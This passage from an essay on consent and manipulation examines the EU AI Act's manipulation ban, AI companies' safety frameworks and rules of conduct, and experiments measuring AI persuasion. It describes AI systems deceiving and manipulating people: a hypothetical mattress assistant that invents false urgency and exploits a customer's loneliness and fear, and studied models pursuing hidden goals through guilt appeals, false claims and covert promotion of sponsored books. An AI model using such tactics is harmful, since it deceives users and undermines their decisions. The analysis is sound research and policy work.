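Consent is harder to treat this way. The fact that a surgeon either operates or doesn't isn't enough to explain why. People either take an umbrella or leave it at home, although the chance of rain comes in degrees. The sceptic can say that the surgeon likewise weighs the strength of the consent along with everything else before deciding whether to operate.

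The better explanation is that valid consent and valid refusal settle some questions that would otherwise be open to weighing. If a competent Jehovah's Witness freely refuses a blood transfusion, his doctors may not give it to him, however much good it would do him. If his refusal were only one consideration to be weighed against others, a large enough benefit would always override it. His protection would also depend on how well he had resisted pressure, so a doctor who had first frightened him a little would need a smaller benefit to override his refusal than one who had left him alone.

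A threshold also gives people equal standing. An anxious patient may find it much harder to say no than a retired judge does, but if both can refuse reasonably easily, they have an equal say over their own treatment. If decisions were instead weighted by how easily the person could refuse, the judge's would count for more, and the people most used to deferring to doctors would have the least control over their treatment.

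The sceptic can fairly object that a patient just above the threshold decides for himself, while someone almost exactly like him just below it may not. The two-line design makes the difference less abrupt, and doctors can still give weight to the wishes of people below the threshold. Some unfairness remains, but it seems less serious than letting a large enough benefit override anyone's refusal.

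Mandava and Millum's account uses a threshold for consent, which is either valid or not, but weighs the wrong of manipulating the patient against other considerations. A doctor who sulks until her patient agrees may therefore have his permission to treat him and still owe him an apology.

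## What limits do current rules set on influence by AI systems?

A hospital that doubts a patient's consent can send someone to talk to him, but a chatbot may hold millions of conversations that nobody reviews. Rules for AI systems therefore have to prevent most problems in advance. Current rules from lawmakers and companies use different criteria. The European Union's AI Act sets limits based on how far a system impairs people's decisions and how much harm follows. AI companies' safety frameworks set limits based on what a model could do if misused. Companies' rules of conduct for their models mostly forbid manipulation without using any measure of it.

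### The European ban

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU, and manipulation comes first. The European Commission sets out the provision, Article 5(1)(a), in guidelines that it issued in February 2025. Taken phrase by phrase, it works like this:

- It covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so it binds the company that sells a chatbot and the business that runs one.
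- The system must deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The techniques must aim at, or result in, "materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people.
- They must do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- The impairment must lead people to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
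- The decision must cause someone "significant harm", or be "reasonably likely" to.

The Act gives no figure for "materially", "appreciably", "significant" or "reasonably likely", though all are matters of degree. The Commission groups the phrases into four conditions (a system on the market or in use, a listed technique, a material distortion and significant harm) and says that all four must hold. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the same four. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material but did not change the test for manipulation.

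The Act therefore sets one threshold for control and another for harm, and an influence is illegal only if it passes both. The Commission's guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. Its users can't resist what they don't notice, so on Faden and Beauchamp's theory the chatbot may well control them. But the Commission says the ban doesn't cover it, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Under the theory of consent, though, a doctor who controls her patient for his own good still lacks his permission.

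The formula for deciding under uncertainty gives some support to the harm condition. If the loss from blocking a legitimate influence is 1 (B) and the loss from allowing a controlling one is only 0.05 (H), the cut-off is about 95 per cent, so a regulator should leave nearly harmless influences alone unless it is almost certain that they control people. But a hospital committee includes in H the wrong of treating someone without his permission. The Commission's main types of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic, so being controlled doesn't count as a harm in itself.

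Wrongly treating a legitimate influence as prohibited could also lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because these fines are the highest in the Act.

### Reading the words of degree

The Commission explains "materially" and "appreciably" with more words of degree. A material distortion has a substantial impact rather than a minor influence, and an appreciable impairment substantially reduces someone's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. These definitions can't identify the last lawful conversation in a series of 100 ordered by degree of influence. They do rule out drawing the line near either end, and a rule's purpose can usually do little more than that.

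EU consumer law gives the authorities somewhat broader grounds to act. Its rules on unfair commercial practices require proof only that a practice was likely to change a customer's decision, not that it did. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead people if a seller presents it in a way that distorts their decision. The physician who gives only the survival rate does something similar.

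Consumer law also specifies whose resistance counts. An authority should normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects, and EU law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Faden and Beauchamp would look at the particular person instead. The average person is a poor standard for judging a chatbot that adapts to each user. The Commission allows authorities to examine particular individuals when a system tailors its manipulation to them, which protects a deferential customer better than the average-person standard does.

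Article 5(1)(b) of the Act prohibits systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it sets a lower threshold for people with these vulnerabilities. It still requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired. The Commission reasons that these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions and to protect themselves.

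Whether harm is "significant" depends on its severity, duration and reversibility, and on how many people are harmed and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually fall below the threshold. The Commission adds that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, which is hard to reconcile with counting victims. A system that tricked ten million people out of five euros each would take €50 million without significantly harming any one of them, and it is unclear whether the ban would apply.

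Harm is "reasonably likely" if it plausibly follows from the technique and the company could have foreseen it. A company isn't responsible under this provision if a user becomes depressed because of events in his life that the company couldn't know about. Taking precautions also helps the company's case.

The ban applies only when several conditions are met at once, which makes it narrower than any one of them suggests. Suppose an authority is 80 per cent sure that a chatbot used a manipulative technique, 80 per cent sure that this appreciably impaired users' decisions, and 80 per cent sure that significant harm was reasonably likely. If these judgments are independent, it should be only about 51 per cent sure that the ban applies (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). In practice the judgments are probably linked, since a technique that clearly impairs people's decisions is also more likely to harm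 them, so the right figure lies between 51 and 80 per cent.

### Manipulation that nobody intends

The Commission thinks the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to limit it to deliberate cases. For example, a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because people reward it for responses that happen to manipulate them. The ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

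Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses that the ban applies even when no one intends to manipulate. It recounts that the Commission first proposed banning only subliminal techniques, and that amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones.

This departs considerably from the 1986 theory. Under that theory, a chatbot that had learned, without anyone intending it, to exploit people's loneliness could not control them, just as an illness could not. The Act is easier to defend on this point, since a company that sells a chatbot is responsible for it and can usually test and change it.

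The Act also in effect uses the 1986 test of resistibility. One of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. Hidden influence is the Commission's main concern, but the ban could also cover a chatbot that openly wears its users down.

### Where lawful persuasion ends

The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, so its scope depends largely on how the Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. The Commission describes persuasion as accurate and open about the system's aims and workings, and says it supports people's ability to judge for themselves. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation mostly works covertly, often exploits weaknesses or biases, and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense.

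The Commission illustrates the difference between persuasion and manipulation with two systems that analyse customers' emotions. The persuasive one does so openly, to give customers better support. The manipulative one secretly infers when shoppers are most likely to buy and then offers them products at higher prices. These are easy cases, because the second system is both hidden and bad for shoppers. They don't show how to classify a system that secretly detects which callers are upset and treats them more gently, or one that tells customers it reads their moods and charges them more anyway.

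Consent can change whether the Commission considers an influence manipulative. In its view, a language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if the learner knows about them and freely agrees to the course. This makes sense, since someone can reasonably agree in advance to an influence she won't notice at the time. It also shows that the Commission doesn't object to covertness alone.

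Compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, also makes it more likely that a company is engaged in lawful persuasion. Compliance works better as evidence than as a definition, because data protection laws already require companies to be open with people about what they do with personal data. Defining lawful persuasion partly by its being lawful would be circular.

The Commission requires persuasion to be open about its aims, so it has a better answer than Sunstein to the case of James, who used sound arguments to drive his cousin to suicide. A chatbot with James's purpose would pass Sunstein's test because it would engage its user's ability to reflect. But the Commission would not count this as persuasion, because the chatbot would conceal its objective.

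### Thresholds for what a model can do

The AI Act also imposes duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which other businesses build into their products. These companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the code requires them to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce and reassess it.

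The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, where the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It therefore covers persuasion, which Article 5 does not restrict. This makes more sense as a concern about how many people a system influences than about how much it controls each of them, since persuasion would be at the harmless end of a scale of control. A system that argued tirelessly with a whole electorate on behalf of one government could do great damage even if every voter could resist it.

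Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, called a "critical capability level", to its safety rules in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches this level if, by talking to people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in situations that the laboratory has identified as high-stakes, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

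Like the AI Act, this threshold combines influence with harm. But it concerns what a model could do if someone misused it, so Google DeepMind can act before anyone is harmed. The drawback is that a model well below the threshold may still manipulate ordinary customers every day. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how effectively and how readily a model manipulates people, but the threshold depends only on capability.

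Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. Before public release, a model that reaches it needs a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff also consider what other companies' models can do, because releasing a model adds less risk if a rival has already released an equally manipulative one with weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company followed it, the least careful would set the standard for the rest. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes but points out that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

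OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, once had a threshold of this sort but dropped it. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. Persuasion would have been rated critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. That is close to the irresistible end of Faden and Beauchamp's scale, although it would involve no threats.

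OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version in April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It does not track persuasion or include it among the five "research categories" that OpenAI studies for possible tracking later. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached the medium grade for persuasion. OpenAI says it instead handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

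News coverage has made it unclear whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still tracks persuasion. In August 2026 Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) included harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas. But on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced that a new model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, linked to the April 2025 version, which doesn't track persuasion. This may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August.

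Persuasion seems to fit badly with OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability, which require the harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda existed long before chatbots, and it usually does its damage slowly enough for people to respond. Google DeepMind also notes that the harm is slow, but concludes only that manipulation doesn't justify the most expensive security measures. Slow harm is a better reason to respond lightly than not to respond at all, particularly since beliefs that change gradually may also be hard to change back.

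### Rules of conduct

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and influences how Anthropic trains it. Under the constitution, Claude may change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. These rules apply whether or not the manipulation would cause harm.

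The constitution also warns that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that they would be upset to learn about. This test resembles Sunstein's remark that people feel betrayed when they discover a manipulation, and Blumenthal-Barby's question about what someone's attitude would be if she knew about the influence. Like them, it can miss pressure that is applied openly, such as an undisguised guilt trip.

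OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI left its "red line" principles unchanged. One of these is that it won't allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

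thezvi contrasts the Model Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference matters most in borderline cases. Rules are easier to check, but thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when the answer is difficult. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment, and outsiders can't easily predict where that judgment will draw the line.

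A complete ban on manipulation removes the question of how much is acceptable, but someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation. Cohen would say that these rules, read strictly, forbid a good deal of tact and play. For example, a chatbot helping a father get his daughter out of her pyjamas might have to explain to her why children need clothes instead of playfully coaxing her.

Still, a company can adopt a stricter rule than a legislature can. Nobody is fined if a chatbot leaves out harmless flattery, so blocking a legitimate influence does little harm (B in the formula is small), and the cut-off should be low. The rule also works only as well as models are trained to follow it. CNA reports that OpenAI has admitted its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

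### A right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book, Sunstein argues for a legal right not to be manipulated, which would fall between a narrow ban and a company's promise. He thinks an approximate definition is enough if the law starts with the worst cases, in which companies trick people out of money or time. His own test of sufficient reflection leaves some cases unclear, but a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel is a clear case of manipulation.

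This is a reasonable response to vagueness, since a court can recognise clear cases without knowing where the doubtful ones begin. Once the right exists, though, people will bring less clear cases, and judges will have to draw the line that Sunstein left open. Until then, a company designing a checkout page would have to guess where the line is. The law could reduce this problem by listing specific forbidden practices, but the list would miss new ones.

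Sunstein's definition does not require harm, but he selects the first cases by what people lose. Unlike the AI Act, he would not require the loss to be significant, so a system that takes five euros from each of ten million people would be an obvious target.

### An insistent shopping assistant

Suppose an online shop in the EU uses an AI assistant to sell mattresses, and a customer with a bad back is hesitating over one that costs €600. The assistant sends him five messages, each more insistent than the one before:

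1. It explains accurately why the mattress would suit him.
2. It repeats the recommendation and adds genuine reviews from satisfied customers.
3. It tells him that it has worked hard on his case and will be very disappointed if he buys something worse.
4. It tells him, falsely, that only one is left and that the price will go up in ten minutes.
5. Having inferred from the conversation that he is lonely and frightened of illness, it warns him that his back will soon cripple him, and that nobody will be there to help, unless he buys tonight. He takes out a loan that he can't repay.

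| Rule | What it measures | First message likely to break it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Impaired decisions and significant harm | Message 5 |
| EU code of practice | Risk from the underlying model | None |
| Google DeepMind's critical level | Capability for severe harm through misuse | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capabilities other than persuasion | None |
| Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | Kind of influence | Message 3 |
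| Sunstein's proposed right | Lack of sufficient reflection, starting with the worst cases | Message 4 |

Message 3 resembles the displeased doctor example, except that the assistant probably feels no disappointment. Anthropic's rule forbids inaccurate emotional appeals, including this one. The Model Spec's emphasis on honesty and on users' own decisions also weighs against it. The message may be a deceptive technique under the AI Act, but few customers would buy a mattress to avoid disappointing a program.

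Message 4 is a lie, but the AI Act probably doesn't prohibit it. The false deadline could well impair the customer's decision, but a man who ends up with a decent mattress he can afford has hardly suffered significant harm. EU consumer law can still apply because, as the Commission notes, it doesn't require significant harm. Anthropic's constitution lets a shop that builds its assistant on Claude restrict it to talking about mattresses, but explicitly bars the shop from having it create false urgency against a customer's interests.

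In message 5 the assistant exploits a weakness, distorts the customer's decision and leaves him in debt, so all the conditions of Article 5(1)(a) are plausibly met. Whether a €600 loan is significant harm depends on his circumstances. If he were wealthy and barely affected by the cost, the same message might be legal under the Act. If the assistant had targeted him because he was poor, Article 5(1)(b) could also apply.

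The frameworks that measure capability don't apply to any of the five messages. Buying a mattress isn't a high-stakes decision in Google DeepMind's sense, and even 100 million such sales would total €60 billion, well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Even if the company that made the underlying model had assessed the model's power to manipulate whole populations and correctly found the risk acceptable, that wouldn't protect the shop's customer.

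## Can experiments show where an AI system falls on the scale?

Legal limits such as the AI Act's ban depend on how much a system impairs people's decisions, so applying them requires evidence of that impairment. Since 2025, researchers have tested the influence of AI systems on tens of thousands of people. Most of their experiments measure how much a conversation changes people's opinions, not how much control the system gains over them.

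An AI system has no single place on the scale, because Faden and Beauchamp rank influences rather than their sources. The same chatbot can explain a mortgage honestly to one customer and frighten another into signing. At best, an experiment can show where a particular model's behavior under particular instructions falls on the scale.

### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive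 conversation.

The average version of the AI moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models, offering plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

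But the most persuasive versions also tended to be the least accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models got about 30 per cent of their claims wrong, almost twice the average rate.

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems beat the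 debaters by 4.6 points. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points further than the neutral chat, and the AI systems beat them by 5.9.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their own past conversations. After about eight hours with it, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

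### Why a large effect need not mean control

The size of a change in someone's opinion doesn't show where the influence falls on the scale. A well-informed friend can raise your support for a policy from 20 to 90 by giving you good reasons, without controlling you at all, while a liar you see through won't change your view. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims than the same model did when told to use facts and evidence, but it wasn't significantly more persuasive. Ranking influences by effect size would therefore place the two versions at about the same point, although only one was told to lie.

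The large effects didn't necessarily come from good arguments. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate claims. Participants also seemed largely unable to detect false claims, since their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Nobody pressured them, and they could end the conversation after two exchanges. But those who believed false claims misunderstood the issue, which on Faden and Beauchamp's theory can be enough to defeat autonomy.

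As a rough estimate, if false claims persuade as well as true ones, and all the persuasion comes from the claims, then about 30 per cent of the 15.9 points, or nearly 5 points, came from false information. An experiment that reports only the total does not show this share.

The AI's advantage over the debaters is harder to place on the scale, because it seems to come from the amount of information the AI provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

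Thirty-seven claims may give someone more reasons to weigh, or they may be more than anyone can weigh in a quarter of an hour, so that people give in to the apparent strength of the case without assessing it. The first would be close to rational persuasion, and the second would fail Sunstein's test of sufficient reflection. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, and that the AI's effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. This is some evidence for the first explanation, but it isn't strong because both effects were so small by the follow-up.

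### A laboratory tests manipulation

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to separate manipulation from other kinds of influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds, or a choice between two fictional food supplements.

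One group chatted with a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, through manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to guilt. For a second group, the model had the same kind of hidden goal, but the researchers did not tell it to manipulate and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group used no AI and turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The table, based on the researchers' counts, gives the percentage of participants who switched sides among those who at first leaned away from the option that the model or the cards promoted.

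| Task | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Comparing the two AI groups is a better test of manipulation than comparing AI with cards, because the model had the same goals in both groups but used different methods. The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference for supplements but not for policies or investments. Among investors who already leaned towards the promoted fund, however, 49 per cent came to favour it much more strongly with the instruction, compared with 42 per cent without it. So manipulation sometimes adds to an effect, but most of the AI's lead over the cards in the investment task didn't depend on an instruction to manipulate.

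The researchers report their main results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. In the policy task, 232 people switched sides after talking to the model with only a hidden goal and 276 did not, so the odds of switching were about 0.84. With the cards, 174 switched and 379 did not, so the odds were about 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83.

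An odds ratio depends on what the AI is compared with. The manipulative model's ratio was higher for policies (2.10) than for supplements (1.42), even though it won over a smaller share of people on policies. The supplement cards it was compared with looked like reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. The persuasiveness of the cards is irrelevant to whether a customer could have resisted the chatbot.

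Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest and manipulative parts of a conversation may both contribute to it. For ethical reasons, they also limited participants' possible losses to a small bonus, so the experiments provide little evidence of how people respond when they fear losing their savings or their doctor.

### Counting tactics

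Researchers can also look for manipulative tactics in what a model writes. Akbulut's team used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight such tactics. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. But people in the first group didn't change their minds much more often. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged some group of outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

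*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models without human participants, using 660 prompts designed to provoke "dark patterns", or design tricks that work against users' intentions. Its six categories include favouring the developer's own products, encouraging users to see the chatbot as a friend, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. Other language models judged the responses. Across 14 models, dark patterns appeared in 48 per cent of responses on average, ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Developers have since released many newer models, and the results don't measure how often ordinary users meet dark patterns, because the prompts were designed to provoke them.

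Even an up-to-date count wouldn't show whether anyone could resist. If a chatbot claims to miss its user, one person may stay up all night talking to it while another closes the window. The benchmark's tactics also differ in how easily users can resist them. A user can ignore a boast about the developer's products, but can't resist a distorted summary of a document they haven't read. One of the six categories, producing harmful content such as advice on committing crimes, needn't influence the user at all. The 48 per cent figure gives all six categories the same weight, even though they don't all reduce a user's control to the same extent.

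Counts of manipulation also depend on who does the labelling. Akbulut's automated judge agreed with experts about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set of harder cases. When experts labelled a small sample of these harder cases, they agreed with the automated judge only slightly more than chance, and with lay raters no more than chance. This is what we would expect if Cohen is right that manipulation has clear cases but no clear boundary.

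### Measures that come closer to resistibility

A randomised experiment can show how similar people respond when something makes it easier to resist an influence, but not whether a particular person who gave in could have resisted. Researchers have tried this by disclosing the influence, rebutting it, and waiting. They have also told people how an influence worked and asked them whether they stood by their choice.

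Telling people that a message comes from an AI does little to change how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages about policies moved readers by 9.74 points on average. Labels naming the author as AI or human made no significant difference, although 94.6 per cent of those who saw the labels believed them.

Telling people what an AI is trying to do reduces its influence much more than labelling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its goal. People who saw no notice moved by 12.6 points, and people who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved by 13.1. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and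 the order to conceal its purpose. They moved by 6.3 points. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI, as at least 98 per cent did in every group.

People could resist about half of the influence once they knew its purpose, which suggests that much of the effect depended on hiding that purpose. But some of those who saw the instructions may have dismissed good arguments because a campaign was behind them. The group that saw the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative than the other groups did, although everyone talked to the same chatbot. The remaining effect of 6.3 points is just as ambiguous. People may still have found the arguments good, or they may have been unable to resist the influence even though they knew about it. Disclosure alone can't distinguish these explanations, which put the influence at very different places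 on the scale.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which a model persuaded people to believe a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted each of its false claims. Participants' belief fell to 5.81 points below its level before the persuasion. The model's influence was therefore reversible, but only with help that a real swindler wouldn't provide. The result doesn't show that people could have resisted it on their own.

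An AI's rebuttal is also a form of influence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about these events. If models can move people both towards and away from such theories, a successful rebuttal might show only that people tend to believe whoever they heard last. There is some evidence that truth helps, however. In the 2026 experiments on creating conspiracy beliefs, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points after talking to a model that argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent after talking to one that argued for it.

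In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

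Testing people again after a delay mainly shows how long an influence lasts. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint may be calm by the following week, and a good argument can stay with someone for life. Fading matters for opinions, which people can revise, but it doesn't help a patient who has already had an operation because of that influence.

**Endorsement.** Blumenthal-Barby suggested asking what someone's attitude to an influence would be if she knew about it, and a shopping experiment comes close to doing so. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue, having secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of readers chose one. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2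 per cent did, and fewer than a quarter of these readers noticed any bias. Warning readers and labelling the sponsored books lowered the share choosing a sponsored book only to 55.5 per cent, which wasn't a significant change.

Because sponsorship was assigned at random, the sponsored books can't have suited readers better on average than the others. A chatbot that only tried to match books to readers would have led them to a sponsored one about a fifth of the time. The roughly 40 extra percentage points therefore came from something other than the readers' own tastes. This is better evidence of manipulation than a large effect alone.

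Readers could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar. The researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by about 1 point among those who had used the search engine. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. That conclusion seems too strong, because only 30 to 39 per cent had chosen the book over the dollar. A fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of those readers changed their minds, and the readers who took the dollar had never shown much attachment to their book. People may also stand by a choice because they don't like to admit that someone fooled them.

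None of these experiments asked people to try to resist. Researchers could offer readers a few cents to choose a book the chatbot hadn't promoted, and raise the offer until most of them accepted. If ten cents were enough, the influence would be easy to resist. Refusing a larger offer wouldn't be enough to show control, because someone who had found a book she loved would also turn down a good deal of money. The best evidence of control would be that people followed the chatbot even though they knew its purpose and had a reason not to, and later regretted it. An experiment like this would still leave open how much resistance it is reasonable to expect.

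An experiment would produce average results, whereas Faden and Beauchamp's criterion is about the particular person. A chatbot that most people can resist may still control others. In Google DeepMind's experiments, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States on nearly every measure.

### Two points among ten million people

Suppose a company's chatbot talks to ten million voters before a referendum, and support for one side rises from 49 to 51 per cent. This two-point shift means 200,000 people changed their minds, enough to change the result. If the chatbot told the truth and every voter could easily have disagreed with it, then it controlled nobody, and its influence falls at the noncontrolling end of Faden and Beauchamp's scale.

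An experiment that found a two-point effect wouldn't establish all of this. Most of the political experiments measure average ratings from 0 to 100. Among ten million people, the average would rise by two points if everyone's support went from 60 to 62 and nobody changed sides, or if 200,000 people went from complete opposition to complete support and everyone else stayed the same. In the second case the chatbot might have controlled 200,000 people, and each of them should count on the scale. Small risks of control also add up. If each conversation had a one in a thousand chance of controlling the voter, the chatbot would control about 10,000 people over ten million conversations.

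The difficult case is one in which a chatbot controls nobody, yet the company behind it decides a referendum. A critic can say that the scale is useless for dealing with AI if it shows nothing happening in such a case. Akbulut and colleagues note that slight harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that persuasive AI could give more power to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they argue for.

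Defenders of the scale can reasonably reply that reaching more people doesn't make an influence more controlling. A doctor's sigh is no harder to resist when she sighs at a thousand patients instead of one. If reach mattered in this way, an accurate health warning to ten million smokers might count as more controlling than a threat to beat up one man, and a patient's consent could become invalid because of conversations with other patients that she knew nothing about.

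The critic can answer that the company did control the result, which is true if it could reliably have brought about whichever result it wanted. But controlling a result is different from controlling the people who produce it. A political party that can afford far more advertising than its rivals may also decide an election without making any voter's choice less her own, and people who object to this are usually objecting to unequal power. So the two-point shift shouldn't affect where the system falls on the continuum, and lawmakers who care about such shifts need a second measure, of how much influence one actor has over a collective decision.

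That measure would have to account for time. If the shift in the referendum faded as quickly as the AI's effects did in the 2026 study, only about 14 per cent of it, or roughly 28,000 of the 200,000 people, would remain after ten months. A single round of conversations would therefore matter most shortly before a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, and many people already talk to a chatbot every week.
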